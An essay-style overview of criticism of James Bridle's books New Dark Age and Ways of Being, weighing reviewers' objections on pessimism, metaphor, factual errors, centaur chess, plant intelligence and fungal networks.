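# Criticism and influence of James Bridle's technology writing

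## Who James Bridle is and what the two books argue

James Bridle (born 1980) is a British artist and writer concerned with how computers affect people's understanding of the world. Bridle, who uses they/them pronouns, took a master's degree in computer science and cognitive science at University College London and, according to their own biography, wrote a 2004 dissertation on creative uses of artificial intelligence (AI). They worked in publishing, then made art about military drones and surveillance, wrote a column for the *Observer*, coined the label "New Aesthetic" for signs of digital technology and machine vision appearing in the physical world, and published a widely shared essay on disturbing children's videos on YouTube. They set out the thinking behind this work in two books, which reviewers and scholars have argued over. *New Dark Age* (2018, new edition 2023) is about how computing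 obscures the world it is supposed to explain, and *Ways of Being* (2022) is about intelligence in animals, plants and machines.

### *New Dark Age*

Bridle begins *New Dark Age* (2018) by complaining that technology transformed the planet and its societies over the last century, but that people's understanding of both did not keep pace. Bridle explains this gap historically, starting with the weather.

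In 1916 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker serving with an ambulance unit on the Western Front, worked out a weather forecast by hand from observations made across Europe on 20 May 1910. He divided the continent into a grid and used the equations of the atmosphere to calculate how conditions would change hour by hour. The results were wildly wrong, but in Bridle's view the method was good and lacked only speed. The second chapter of *New Dark Age* traces this method from Richardson to John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb and who in 1945 endorsed a proposal to forecast the weather by machine and eventually control it. "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control," von Neumann wrote, and Bridle suggests reading this as the founding statement of computational thought. The first machine used to forecast the weather was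 the ENIAC, which the US Army wanted for artillery tables and which was used in its early years mostly for calculations for thermonuclear bombs. In 1950 meteorologists used it to produce the first automated twenty-four-hour forecast, which took almost exactly twenty-four hours to compute.

This history produced what Bridle calls *computational thinking*, the belief that enough data and computing power can explain and solve any problem. Bridle distinguishes it from "solutionism", the cruder idea that there is an app for everything. Computational thinking goes deeper than this opinion about computers because it is an assumption, often unconscious, that the world really is something a computer can represent.

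Bridle gives two reasons why people come to suppose this. The first is that models project past data forward on the assumption that nothing will change radically. They leave out whatever is ambiguous, hard to measure or unprecedented, so people consider only the futures a machine can calculate. The second is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated answer over one's own observations. Bridle cites research on this, including a simulator study at NASA's Ames centre in which crews preparing for take-off received contradictory fire warnings. Of the crews following an automated system, 75 per cent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using a paper checklist. The crews with the automated system also decided faster and talked less. Bridle interprets this to mean that an instant answer spares people the effort of looking further, and that most people, most of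 the time, will accept it.

The next step concerns *opacity*, which means that the people a system affects cannot see or understand how it works, whether by design or because it is too complex. Early computers were fairly easy to follow. The ENIAC's operators could recognise one phase of the weather calculation by the three-note jig of the card shuffler. In 1948 IBM installed a successor, the SSEC, behind plate glass in a former shoe shop on East 57th Street in New York. Crowds watched it run for months without knowing that it was simulating a hydrogen bomb. Bridle sees this as close to the exact moment when military computing, and the faith in prediction and control that came with it, disappeared from public view.

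The fifth chapter of *New Dark Age* uses a modern example from finance. It recounts a bicycle ride of about sixty miles that Bridle made in the winter of 2014–15 for an earlier project called "The Nor". Bridle rode from an unmarked data centre in Slough to another in Basildon, which handle trades for the London and New York stock exchanges. Microwave dishes relay prices along the route, because a trader who learns of a price change a millisecond early can profit from it. Some of the dishes are on the roof of Hillingdon, a public hospital that inspectors had criticised for its staffing and poor maintenance. Those who can pay for the speed see the market clearly, while everyone else, including pension savers, doesn't know there is anything to see.

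Bridle connects opacity with power most directly in an account of an Amazon warehouse at Rugeley in Staffordshire. The building is the size of nine football pitches, and Amazon stocks it using a technique called "chaotic storage". As Bridle describes it, Amazon places goods where they shorten the routes between items, which puts books next to saucepans and televisions among children's toys. If the goods were sorted by category, as a person would sort them, a worker collecting a novel, a pan and a toy for one parcel would have to cross most of the floor. Every item has a barcode, and a computer tracks its location, much as it tracks data on a hard drive.

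No one can find anything in such a place unaided, so each worker carries a handheld device that directs them from one location to the next, over as much as fifteen miles a day. The device also records where they go and how fast. Bridle reports that workers lose points, and therefore money, for lateness, toilet breaks and falling behind.

Because this layout requires pickers only to follow instructions on a screen, they need no knowledge of the stock, no schooling and not even the local language, which makes them easy to hire and replace. They move constantly along separate routes, so they have little chance to talk to colleagues, let alone organise. Knowledge that a storekeeper once carried in their head now sits in the system and belongs to its owner. Customers see only a button on a web page. Bridle argues that opacity lets an old motive, profit, pass for the neutral logic of a machine,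 but does not claim that Amazon's executives set out to produce these working conditions.

Bridle does not think that exposing hidden systems solves the problem they pose, and the last chapter of *New Dark Age* disputes an especially confident claim that it does. In 2013 Eric Schmidt of Google told a private conference that the Rwandan genocide of 1994 could not have happened if everyone had owned a smartphone, because the plans would have leaked and somebody would have intervened. Bridle answers that governments already knew a great deal. The US National Security Agency was recording the radio broadcasts that called for extermination, and American satellites photographed roadblocks, mass graves and bodies in the streets. An investigative report that Bridle quotes attributed the failure to intervene to "political, moral, and imaginative weaknesses, not informational ones". Phones can also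 make matters worse. After Kenya's disputed election of 2007, text messages circulated urging people to compile lists of ethnic enemies.

More data may also fail to bring more control because some things are too large to take in. Bridle borrows the philosopher Timothy Morton's word *hyperobject* for a thing so spread out in space and time that nobody can perceive it whole. The climate is one, known only through effects such as a melting ice sheet. The White Review's *James Bridle's 'New Dark Age'* lists nuclear radiation, evolution and the internet as others. Bridle also returns to Richardson, who late in life tried to find out whether the length of a shared border affects the chance of war, and discovered that his sources disagreed wildly about the lengths. A finer measure picks up more of the small bends, so it gives a longer border. Bridle uses this to illustrate the whole argument, that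 closer computation shows an ever more complex world.

Bridle recommends two things. The first is *systemic literacy*, an understanding of how a technology came about, whom it serves and how it connects to other systems. In Bridle's view, learning to code is a good start but not enough, just as knowing how to plumb a sink doesn't teach someone much about water tables or the politics of ageing pipes. Nor should people have to be plumbers to live safely in a house. A 2016 strike in London is an example of such literacy. Couriers for the food delivery service UberEats wanted to protest against a new contract but had no way of reaching their scattered colleagues. They used the app to order pizzas to the protest site and recruited each courier who arrived. Uber briefly gave way.

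The other half is *practical unknowing*, or "cloudy thinking" in the opening chapter, which means acting well while accepting that nobody can understand the whole system. The cloud refers both to the engineers' symbol for whatever part of a network they can ignore and to *The Cloud of Unknowing*, a fourteenth-century work of Christian mysticism. Bridle's practical model is guardianship, an idea from anti-nuclear activism. Guardians keep watch over nuclear waste instead of burying it and wiping the site from the map. They try to do the least harm now and do not pretend to know what later generations will need. Bridle does not argue for giving up computers, and says the survival of billions of people depends on them.

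### The two sources of the title

Critics tend to read the book through one or other of the two writers its title draws on. The phrase comes from H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer. In a 1926 passage that Bridle quotes, Lovecraft calls it a mercy that the human mind cannot connect everything it contains. He warns that people will one day piece together the separate findings of the sciences, and will then either go mad or flee into "the peace and safety of a new dark age". In the final chapter, Bridle returns to this idea and presents the internet as the connected whole that existing ways of thinking cannot survive.

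Bridle takes the other sense of darkness from Virginia Woolf, who wrote in her journal in January 1915, during the First World War, that "the future is dark, which is the best thing the future can be ...". Bridle follows the essayist Rebecca Solnit in reading this as a celebration of uncertainty, because a future that nobody can see is also one that nobody has settled. The darkness of the title stands for people's apparent inability to see what is in front of them and act on it justly, and also for the chance to find other ways of seeing. Bridle says outright that it does not mean nihilism or an absence of knowledge. Whether readers find a prophecy of collapse or an invitation in the book depends on whether they hear mainly Lovecraft or Woolf in it.

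### *Ways of Being*

Bridle later told the broadcaster Krista Tippett that *New Dark Age* was "not a cheery book". The next book, *Ways of Being* (2022), is a good deal warmer, though it opens with a grim discovery. Walking through an old forest in the mountains of Epirus, in Greece, where bears and wolves still live, Bridle finds wooden stakes marked in thick pen. The stakes are part of the energy company Repsol's search for oil. The Nation's *James Bridle's Dream of a Cybernetic Forest* attributes the coordinates on them to Repsol's AI. Bridle, however, writes that finding oil in Epirus does not take AI, though exploiting it does. In 2014 Repsol and IBM's AI division announced joint work on prototype software to help the company manage its reservoirs and choose new oil fields to acquire. Bridle's point is that some of the most advanced technology on earth goes into extracting the fuel that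 does most to heat the planet, and that computing itself needs energy to grow.

Bridle argues that AI has taken this form because venture-funded companies lead its development. Bridle asks the reader to imagine a system with clear goals, the means to sense and act on the world, things it seeks and avoids, and the legal standing to have its needs met. The description fits both an AI and a modern corporation, which seeks growth, avoids lawsuits and falls in its share price, and uses people to sense and act for it. In Bridle's view, these companies build "corporate" intelligence, which is good at oil prospecting, financial trading, facial recognition and beating people at chess. Films and news reports repeat this narrow idea of intelligence until the public takes it for intelligence in general.

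Bridle contrasts it with the *more-than-human* world, in which animals, plants and other beings are participants rather than a backdrop to people. Much of the book consists of cases, and Bridle uses many of them to question a condition that people usually place on intelligence. Intelligence need not have a single centre, since an octopus is a confederation of thinking parts. Bridle also maintains that memory doesn't require a brain, because the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when threatened, can learn and remember. Fungal threads grow into the roots of plants and extend them more than a hundredfold, in a partnership so close that it is hard to say where one organism ends.

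Most people carry Neanderthal DNA, and everyone carries around two kilograms of bacteria and other organisms that influence mood and behaviour. Bridle concludes that intelligence is relational, "not something which exists, but something one does", and that it appears in interactions between beings. Tests that break it into separate skills such as planning or self-awareness detect only the parts that resemble human thought.

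In Bridle's account, humans can still know other minds only in part. Bridle uses the biological term *umwelt* for the world as a particular creature experiences it. A tick's umwelt consists of the smell of butyric acid, the warmth of blood and the feel of hair. Bridle warns against putting humans at the centre of everything, and equally against imagining other creatures as poor copies of humans, and holds that most of a plant's experience will stay unknowable. Bridle asks people to respect other living things without first having to understand them, which extends the earlier book's idea of practical unknowing.

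AI plays an odd part in this change of view. In Ayana Young's interview *James Bridle on Modes of Intelligence*, Bridle said that people seem to need to build a toy version of intelligence in a box before they notice the real intelligence all around them.

Bridle's last step is to call for an "ecology of technology", which would study machines through their relations with the world: their materials, their uses and their effects on other lives. If AI is aggressive because it was developed in boardrooms, different surroundings should produce a different AI. Bridle also argues that any system that classifies the world should be open to inspection and renegotiation, since no classification is ever complete. And people should learn to accept a lack of control, whereas von Neumann wanted to control the weather. Machines can help people do this by showing what human senses miss. Time-lapse film,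 for instance, shows the slow spiral a growing shoot makes as it explores the space around it.

Bridle told *Prospect* that the next project would be an attempt to build a computing system using rare plants from northern Greece, which offer a gentler way to extract metal than mining with dynamite and oil. The plants have adapted to metal-rich soils and take up so much metal that people can harvest it from them.

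## Is New Dark Age too pessimistic and too loosely argued?

Most reviewers of Bridle's first book believed its account of what has gone wrong. Penguin Random House's page for the book quotes the *New Yorker* calling it one of the most unsettling and illuminating books about the internet. Critics objected mostly to the conclusions Bridle drew from that account. Several thought Bridle offered no hope, or offered it without good reason. Others distrusted the metaphors, and one published a list of factual slips.

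### Pessimism

In a 2018 *Guardian* review, the novelist Will Self found the book's hopeful passages unconvincing. He wrote that Bridle is so gloomy about machines that the call for a "partnership" with them seems like special pleading. He asked how people who don't know what their machines are doing can tell whether the machines are harming them. Self granted that living with doubt makes good stoical sense for one person, but wasn't sure it would rouse humanity as a whole.

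Tanner Howard, in Rhizome's *Entering the Gray Zone* (2018), objected that Bridle's chapter on finance describes computers that buy and sell shares within fractions of a second but ignores a practical remedy, a financial transaction tax. This small charge on every trade would make much of the business unprofitable, because the traders earn so little on each deal. For example, a firm that made a penny by buying £100 of shares and reselling them at once would pay ten pence if the purchase were taxed at 0.1 per cent. Howard argued that by ignoring such measures, Bridle gives in to the dread they reject elsewhere and underestimates what people can do together.

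The climate chapter of *New Dark Age* gives Howard some support. Bridle lists a few proposals for cutting the energy that data networks use, including a tax on data and the "miracle-material graphene", and dismisses them all in one sentence as "ludicrous, unworkable". Yet a transaction tax would fit Bridle's idea of practical unknowing well, because a government could levy it without understanding any trader's algorithm.

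The Intercept's reviewer wrote in 2018 that the book is fatalistic in assuming that people are stuck with the internet they have, and naively optimistic in suggesting that they can undo its harm by thinking about it differently. The reviewer pointed out that cables and data centres are capital, and that the governments and companies that paid for them expect a return. Bridle comes close to this point in writing that empire now maintains its power through infrastructure, but does not ask who should own that infrastructure. The reviewer wanted Bridle to consider public ownership, or even whether humanity would be better off without the internet.

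Neal Harris of the University of Sussex raised a similar objection in 2019, in a review that Harris called "overwhelmingly positive". Harris argued that the economic system will largely decide how people and machines live together, and that under the present one, technology will almost inevitably be used to watch and repress the disadvantaged. The book left Harris more afraid of big data, and doubtful that Bridle believed in the cooperation it presents as an ideal.

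Howard, Harris and the Intercept's reviewer accept Bridle's diagnosis and want a political response to go with it, but Self disputes part of the diagnosis. Bridle holds that people fail to act partly because they cannot grasp the systems around them. Self thinks people understand these systems well enough, but keep ordering from Amazon because only a great mass of people could change anything, and the technology keeps those people apart. If Self is right, systemic literacy addresses the wrong problem. Bridle's own account of Rwanda, where governments knew about the killing and did not intervene, tends to support Self's view.

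Bridle writes that "nothing here is an argument against technology", because that would be an argument against ourselves. This answers a charge of Luddism that only Self came close to making, when he compared the call for partnership to a weaver smashing a loom to stop the industrial revolution. It doesn't resolve the question of ownership. The example of the London couriers who used UberEats' own app to organise a strike is a better reply. They found a way to act on a system they neither owned nor fully saw, although Uber gave way only briefly.

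The artist Mari Bastashevski defended the book in Burlington Contemporary (2019). Bastashevski reads Bridle as avoiding both utopia and dystopia, because each treats the future as fixed and so relieves people of responsibility for it. People may no longer understand high-frequency trading, for example, but they could still change the conditions under which automated journalism influences automated markets. This reading is a fair account of Bridle's argument, and not far from Howard's tax, but it fits some of Bridle's sentences badly. Bridle writes in the machine learning chapter that the result of opacity is "always and inevitably violence", and warns in the climate chapter that "soon, we shall not be able to think at all". A reader who took either sentence literally would have little reason to pursue systemic literacy.

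### Can people still help a chess computer?

Chess is Bridle's most developed example of people and machines working well together. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov devised "Advanced Chess", also called centaur chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team against another such team. *New Dark Age* goes further, claiming that a skilled player with a computer can defeat even the most powerful program playing alone, even with the weaker computer. Self called the hope that Bridle bases on this "Pollyanna-ish".

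The claim was once true. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) recounts that human-machine teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Programs have improved a great deal since. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) puts them at about 3600 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In the comments below the article, Friedel relays one expert's view that the world champion, with unlimited time, could hope for one draw in ten games. It isn't obvious what a player that much weaker can contribute to a human-machine team.

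Correspondence chess offers the best evidence, because its players may consult any program and take days over a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the world championship with only two more wins than losses, whereas Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more. One of Edwards's wins came from a clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a single win.

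Edwards used to beat opponents by looking further ahead than their software could. In one game the programs of the time recommended castling, which leaves White a pawn ahead in an ending that Black can draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an ending that White wins, too far ahead for the programs to find. Much stronger programs that use neural networks then arrived. Edwards thinks the main hope left for humans may be slow manoeuvring behind a fixed structure of pawns, and tried it in the world final. Edwards needed thirty-seven moves to get Black to advance one pawn. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules, so Edwards tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

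In these games, human-computer teams play each other, so the results don't directly show how a team would do against a computer alone. Near-perfect play may also lead to draws, whether it comes from the human or the computer. But if human judgement still added much, players with better judgement ought to win more often than they do.

Shoresh found more room for cooperation, though in a simulation without any people. The experiment paired Leela, a superhuman program that learned by playing itself, with Maia, which imitates human moves, and a system chose between their moves. The pair showed high potential to play better together than either did alone. Shoresh also trained a network with no chess expertise to recognise which partner had the advantage in a given position, and it outperformed an expert. In principle, then, a weaker, humanlike player can still help a stronger program, but a machine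 may be better than a person at choosing when to use the weaker player's moves.

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of chess studies and distinguished between playing better with a computer's help and synergy, in which the pair does better than either partner alone. Bridle claimed synergy, but the evidence from top-level play no longer supports that claim. This evidence does not refute a weaker idea in the same passage, that people may learn more about how a machine decides by playing alongside it than by analysing its moves afterwards.

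Chess is an easy case of cooperation between people and computers because the player chooses the goal and can ignore the program's advice. A worker in Amazon's warehouse also cooperates with a computer, but Amazon sets the goal and docks the worker's pay. The Quietus' *Cloud Cuckoo Land* asked who should control hybrids like the chess teams, which is a smaller version of the Intercept's question about ownership.

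### Metaphor

Bridle writes early in the book that people need new metaphors more than new technology. ArtReview's *Rage Against the Systems* (2018) praised the book as a "startling call to arms" but found its attempt to build a unifying theory from scattered insights least convincing. The reviewer also worried that people with less progressive aims could take over the phrase "new dark age", as had already happened to Bridle's "New Aesthetic". Howard found the idea of practical unknowing intriguing but underdeveloped, and preferred the media scholar Patrick Jagoda's "network ambivalence", a patient willingness to live with contradictions without giving up on change. Self criticised the idea of the hyperobject and doubted that admitting a thing is ungraspable helps anyone grasp it.

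Bridle has an answer to Self. The senses cannot take in a hyperobject, but *New Dark Age* describes how sensors, records and computers together can make one perceptible. However, Bridle also writes in the same passage that hyperobjects "stand outside both our perception and our measurement". Almost immediately afterwards, Bridle gives measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide: 325 parts per million in 1970, 350 in 1988 and over 400 in 2015. People can learn far more about the climate from numbers like these than from the word "hyperobject", which at best explains why the numbers are so hard to feel.

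In The White Review, the critic Orit Gat made a better case for new metaphors, arguing that many of the images people already have of technology are misleading. "The cloud" makes linked servers sound intangible. A stock exchange still brings to mind men shouting on a trading floor, though computers now do the trading in warehouses far from the City. Gat wondered whether a movement like Occupy could form around places so hard to picture.

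Harris's review suggests that Bridle's images can work in this way. After reading about the microwave dishes on Hillingdon hospital, Harris began to notice phone masts on church steeples. But the dishes really are on the hospital roof, so a reader who pictures them is picturing part of the system that Bridle wants to explain.

The climate chapter pairs two images: a satellite photograph of Arctic ground pitted with lakes, and brain tissue from a patient with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), magnified a hundred times. Both surfaces are full of holes. In *James Bridle, 'New Dark Age'*, a review of the 2023 edition, Powell wrote that they "look identical" and that the parallel is more than superficial.

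The comparison has some basis, since both processes reinforce themselves. In CJD, a misfolded protein makes healthy proteins misfold as well. Thawing permafrost releases methane, which warms the atmosphere and thaws more permafrost. The pictures may help a reader remember this similarity, but they are not evidence of it. They show a landscape with holes made by melting ice and a speck of tissue with holes made by dying nerve cells, and a single photograph cannot show whether its holes are growing.

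The comparison could also mislead, because nobody can cure CJD, whereas people can slow the warming by burning less fuel. Readers who take it seriously are likely to absorb the fatalism that the Intercept complained about. Bridle is also careless with the pictures. The text of *New Dark Age* compares the landscape to "brain scans", but the picture shows tissue under a microscope. The caption to the other picture places the Tuktoyaktuk Peninsula in Siberia, when it is in Arctic Canada.

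By the end of the chapter, the comparison between a damaged planet and a damaged mind has become a literal claim. Carbon dioxide "clouds the mind", Bridle writes, and at 1,000 parts per million human cognitive ability drops by 21 per cent. The source is a controlled experiment on office workers, which is thin evidence for a claim about all humans, let alone for the prediction that nobody will be able to think. Bridle also reports that many schools in California and Texas had exceeded 2,000 parts per million, and people in them could presumably still think.

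### Structure and facts

The book is loosely structured. Its ten chapters, whose titles all begin with C, mix history, reporting and personal memory. The Quietus compared the method to that of the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who valued the essay because it can combine kinds of knowledge and experience that don't reduce to data. Kirkus Reviews found the prose dense in places but the "analytical leaps" illuminating, and Bastashevski thought the research was meticulous. An essay can reasonably lack a systematic argument, but it still has to be factually accurate.

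Read Write Respond's *Clouds and networks* quotes the writer Bryan Alexander on several slips in the book. According to Alexander, Bridle dismisses geoengineering and new materials in less than a sentence, and calls Hollywood paranoid without making clear what that means. Bridle also treats an 1884 lecture by the critic John Ruskin as a description of First World War battlefields, when it could only have anticipated them. Alexander also objects to Bridle's statement that technology companies are still mostly white, because it ignores the large numbers of Asian people who work in them.

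The last of these is worse than Alexander suggests. Bridle uses the make-up of the workforce to explain why some cameras failed to recognise faces that were not white. The only supporting figure is that 6.74 per cent of Hewlett-Packard's American staff were black in 2009, from which readers cannot tell how many were Asian or who tested the cameras. Bridle's first example, a camera that displayed a message asking whether someone had blinked when a Taiwanese-American woman tried to photograph her family, was made by Nikon, a Japanese company.

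A more important claim is that data centres have about the same carbon footprint as airlines. Bridle reports that in 2015 data centres used 416.2 terawatt-hours of electricity, about 3 per cent of the world's supply, and caused 2 per cent of global emissions. The White Review, Harris and the Quietus repeated the comparison with aviation. According to the notes to *New Dark Age*, the figures come from a single newspaper article, published in the *Independent* in January 2016. The two percentages don't fit together well. Unless data centres ran on unusually dirty power, 3 per cent of electricity could cause 2 per cent of emissions only if power stations produced two-thirds of all emissions, and they produce well under half.

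Later estimates also count against the claim. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same equipment, but on these numbers data centres took another nine years to reach Bridle's figure for 2015. The agency put the resulting emissions at around 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with nearly 950 million for aviation in 2023. It also expected data centres' electricity use to more than double by 2030, so Bridle was right to worry about the growth, even though the comparison with aviation was wrong.

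In the book's next paragraph, Bridle wrote that if Bitcoin kept growing, by 2019 it would need as much power as the entire United States produced. Its actual power use came nowhere near that level. Bridle had extrapolated from past growth as if nothing would change, which is the same habit Bridle criticises in computational thinking. The White Review repeated the forecast but left out the condition that Bitcoin keep growing.

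Bridle can also overstate the findings of a sound source. The climate chapter quotes the scientists Paul Williams and Manoj Joshi, who modelled a doubling of carbon dioxide and found that moderate or worse turbulence became 40 to 170 per cent more frequent on winter transatlantic flights. They concluded that flights would be bumpier by mid-century. A few pages later Bridle refers to "the collapse of the transatlantic jet routes".

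Bridle treated the story of the army's failed tank detector more carefully than some readers did. In the story, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden in a forest. It works perfectly on test photographs but no better than chance in the field. The photographs with tanks were all sunny and those without were cloudy, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In *New Dark Age*, Bridle introduces this with "the story goes" and calls it "probably apocryphal". Bridle's source, the blogger Jeff Kaufman, also doubts it in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Powell nonetheless retold it as the history of a real army programme.

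The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, traced printed versions of the story back to 1992 and concluded that the incident probably never happened. In some versions, the photos of tanks were taken in cloudy weather and the photos of empty forest in sunshine. In others, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. Gwern suspects that the story began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, and recommends using real cases of biased data instead.

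The story doesn't support Bridle's moral that artificial intelligence will be "ultimately inscrutable" to people, because it ends with the investigators working out exactly what the machine had learned. Gwern also describes a real experiment from 2016 in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Once they showed people which parts of the pictures the network relied on, almost everyone spotted the problem.

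## The debate over intelligence and ecology in Ways of Being

Reviewers were kinder to Bridle's second book than to the first. The *Washington Post* urged readers to read *Ways of Being* twice, the *Economist* called it an "admirable contribution to the dawning interspecies age", and Kirkus gave it a starred review. Wainwright's review in *Geographical*, *Ways of Being, by James Bridle* (2022), said that humans "have much to learn, and much to lose". The *Nation* found little new information in the book but thought Bridle had synthesised its material beautifully. The *Spectator*'s *We must all become Doctor Dolittles and listen to the wisdom of animals* (2022) agreed that these were "not new thoughts", because the Russian anarchist Pyotr Kropotkin had long ago described mutual aid among animals. Its reviewer thought the new part was the claim that AI could help people learn from other species.

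Some admirers had doubts about the reasoning. O'Toole, in *The genius concealed in the non-human realm*, recommended the book to readers of the *Morning Star* but called it "profoundly utopian", with leaps that sometimes looked like non-sequiturs. In the *New York Times*, Stefan Merrill Block wrote that the human-centred Western outlook Bridle attacks seemed in places too monolithic and out of date. Scholars have published few sceptical reviews, and the fullest case against the book came from Lefroy (2024), an agricultural scientist writing in the magazine *The Skeptic*. In *Panpsychism revived, in James Bridle's "Ways of Being"*, Lefroy accused Bridle of reviving panpsychism, the doctrine that everything has a mind, and of using biology to support an untestable idea.

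### When does adaptation count as intelligence?

Bridle writes that intelligence "is not something to be tested, but something to be recognized". In proto.life's *James Bridle on Their Book "Ways of Being"*, Bridle summed up the book's message as "Everything is alive, everything is intelligent", and added that people can learn from all of it. When the interviewer asked whether this included a chair, Bridle said it did, because intelligence lies in relationships and not in bodies or minds.

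On this view, nothing separates an intelligent system from one that merely adapts. The writer Doug Bierend, quoted in HOLO's *James Bridle Invokes "More-than-Human" as a "Mega-Category" that Includes Everything* (2022), described the more-than-human as a grouping so vast that "the category disappears", leaving only the interactions. That may be a good way to think about ecology, but it makes the word "intelligent" much less informative. Readers marvel at Bridle's octopuses because octopuses can do things that inanimate objects can't.

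Bridle's favourite example comes from experiments in which researchers put food outside an ape's enclosure and left a stick within reach. Chimpanzees and gorillas used the stick, while gibbons ignored it and seemed less clever. Bridle told Vaughan-Lee in *An Ecological Technology* that the gibbons took the sticks at once when the experimenters hung them from the ceiling, because gibbons live in trees and direct their attention upwards. The example is a good argument against a badly designed test, but it also supports testing, since the researchers discovered the gibbons' ability by designing a better test.

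The history of plant research shows that, without good tests, a researcher can be sure of having recognised intelligence that others cannot confirm. The journalist Michael Pollan recounts how Cleve Backster, a polygraph expert, wired up dozens of plants in the 1960s and became convinced that they read human thoughts. Backster also claimed that a plant that had "witnessed" someone stamping on another plant could pick the culprit out of six suspects. Other scientists failed to reproduce these effects.

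Lefroy's best question is how intelligence as Bridle describes it could have evolved. Natural selection acts on things that reproduce, such as genes, individuals or groups, and it is hard to say what would play that role if intelligence exists only between things. Lefroy also complains that Bridle ignores material explanations of what plants do, such as chemical and electrical gradients. This is less convincing, because human brains run on these gradients too. Finding the mechanism therefore doesn't settle whether a plant is intelligent, and it matters more what the mechanism can do.

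In Bioneers' *Are Neurons Overrated?*, the botanist Stefano Mancuso, who favours the idea of plant intelligence, defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems. He shows a film of a root finding the most direct way through a maze to a reward, and says nobody would doubt the root's intelligence if it were a mouse. The philosopher Fred Adams set a stricter standard in *Cognition Wars* (2018). He argues that a thinking creature must not only process information but also represent the world as being a certain way, which means that it can be wrong.

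A mouse that has learned that the cheese in a maze is on the left will turn left even after someone has moved it, because the mouse is acting on a belief that is now false. A root, by contrast, may simply grow towards a higher concentration of some chemical. If the experimenter moves the source, the root follows the new gradient, and no one needs to suppose that it expected anything.

The philosopher Paco Calvo, whose case for cognition without brains Amanda Gefter described in *Nautilus*, thinks plants can do more than follow gradients. His evidence includes climbing beans, whose circling shoots move differently when a pole is nearby. Calvo and Adams disagree about plants, but both treat experiments as relevant to the question. Adams's standard doesn't require neurons, so a plant could in principle meet it. Bridle would do better to accept a standard like this than to attribute intelligence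 to chairs, since most of the animals in *Ways of Being* would meet it and readers would learn something from that.

### The mimosa experiment

*Ways of Being* relies on the biologist Monica Gagliano for its claim that plants remember. Gagliano, Renton, Depczynski and Mancuso described the main experiment in their 2014 paper *Experience Teaches Plants to Learn Faster and Forget Slower in Environments Where It Matters*. According to The Paris Review's *What if plants are smarter than we think—a lot smarter?*, Gagliano put fifty-six potted mimosas on a steel rail and let each fall six inches onto a cushioned surface.

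The researchers dropped the mimosas sixty times in a row, a few seconds apart. The plants folded their leaves at first, but well before the end they had begun to keep them open. To test whether the plants were just exhausted, the researchers shook them, and the leaves folded again. Folding reduces the light a plant receives, which matters more in dim light, and plants grown in dim light stopped responding sooner than plants grown in bright light. When trained plants were dropped again after nearly a month without disturbance, they still tended to keep their leaves open. The researchers concluded that the mimosas had habituated. Habituation is the simplest kind of learning, in which an animal stops reacting to a repeated, harmless stimulus.

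In 2018 the psychologist Robert Biegler argued in a reply, *Insufficient Evidence for Habituation in Mimosa pudica*, that the experiment had not properly excluded simpler explanations such as fatigue. The shaking test is the weak point because, if shaking disturbs a mimosa more than a short fall does, a tired plant might still fold for the shake and not for the fall. Gagliano and two colleagues defended the result in the same journal. Fatigue is a poor explanation for what the plants did a month later, but repeated drops might change a plant's cells in a lasting way that has little to do with learning.

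Bridle told Vaughan-Lee that Gagliano's experiments on plant memory were rigorous, peer reviewed and reproducible. The reproducibility of a related result is doubtful. In 2016 Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate the breeze from a fan with light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, measured them without knowing how each had been trained, and in 2020 reported no sign of learning. Gagliano's team replied that Markel's growing conditions had differed from theirs.

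Bridle also said in the interview that Gagliano had communicated spiritually with the plants, and that Bridle's own experiences with ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic plant brew, had informed the book. Bridle finds it powerful that the scientific and spiritual approaches lead to the same conclusions. But this agreement counts as confirmation only if the two approaches are independent, and Bridle says that Gagliano's spiritual practice helped her prepare the plants and work with them in the laboratory.

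If the mimosa result is sound, it would show that an organism can keep a trace of past events without a brain, which would support Bridle's view that memory doesn't require one. It would not show that a mimosa thinks about falling or that it meets Adams's standard. Researchers have also reported habituation in single-celled organisms.

### Do trees talk through fungi?

The fungal networks matter more to the book because they are its model for how life in general works. In Eurozine's *Intelligence is everywhere*, Bridle said the "first direct encounter" behind the book was with the forest ecologist Suzanne Simard, whose account of trees communicating and sharing resources left Bridle "completely blown away". Chapter 2, "Wood Wide Webs", describes a walk with Simard in a forest outside Vancouver and compares the fungal threads in the soil to the internet.

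Simard's best-known experiment appeared in *Nature* in 1997. Her team grew birch and Douglas fir seedlings side by side, sealed them in bags, and gave each species carbon dioxide with a different carbon isotope to trace where the carbon went. Carbon moved both ways, but the firs received more than they lost, and gained most when the researchers shaded them. Cedar seedlings planted nearby, which partner with a different kind of fungus, took up less carbon. The team inferred that most of the carbon had travelled along shared fungal threads, but because the cedars had taken up some, it could also reach a neighbour through the soil.

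In 2023 Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field evidence in *Positive Citation Bias and Overinterpreted Results Lead to Misinformation on Common Mycorrhizal Networks in Forests*. All three study these fungi, and Jones was one of Simard's co-authors in 1997. They found too little support for two popular claims: that shared networks are widespread in forests, and that seedlings grow better because they receive resources through them. Results varied widely or had other explanations. They found no published, peer-reviewed field evidence for a third claim, that mature trees preferentially send resources and warnings to their own offspring through the network. They also found that unsupported claims about these networks in the scientific literature had doubled over twenty-five years. Simard has defended her research.

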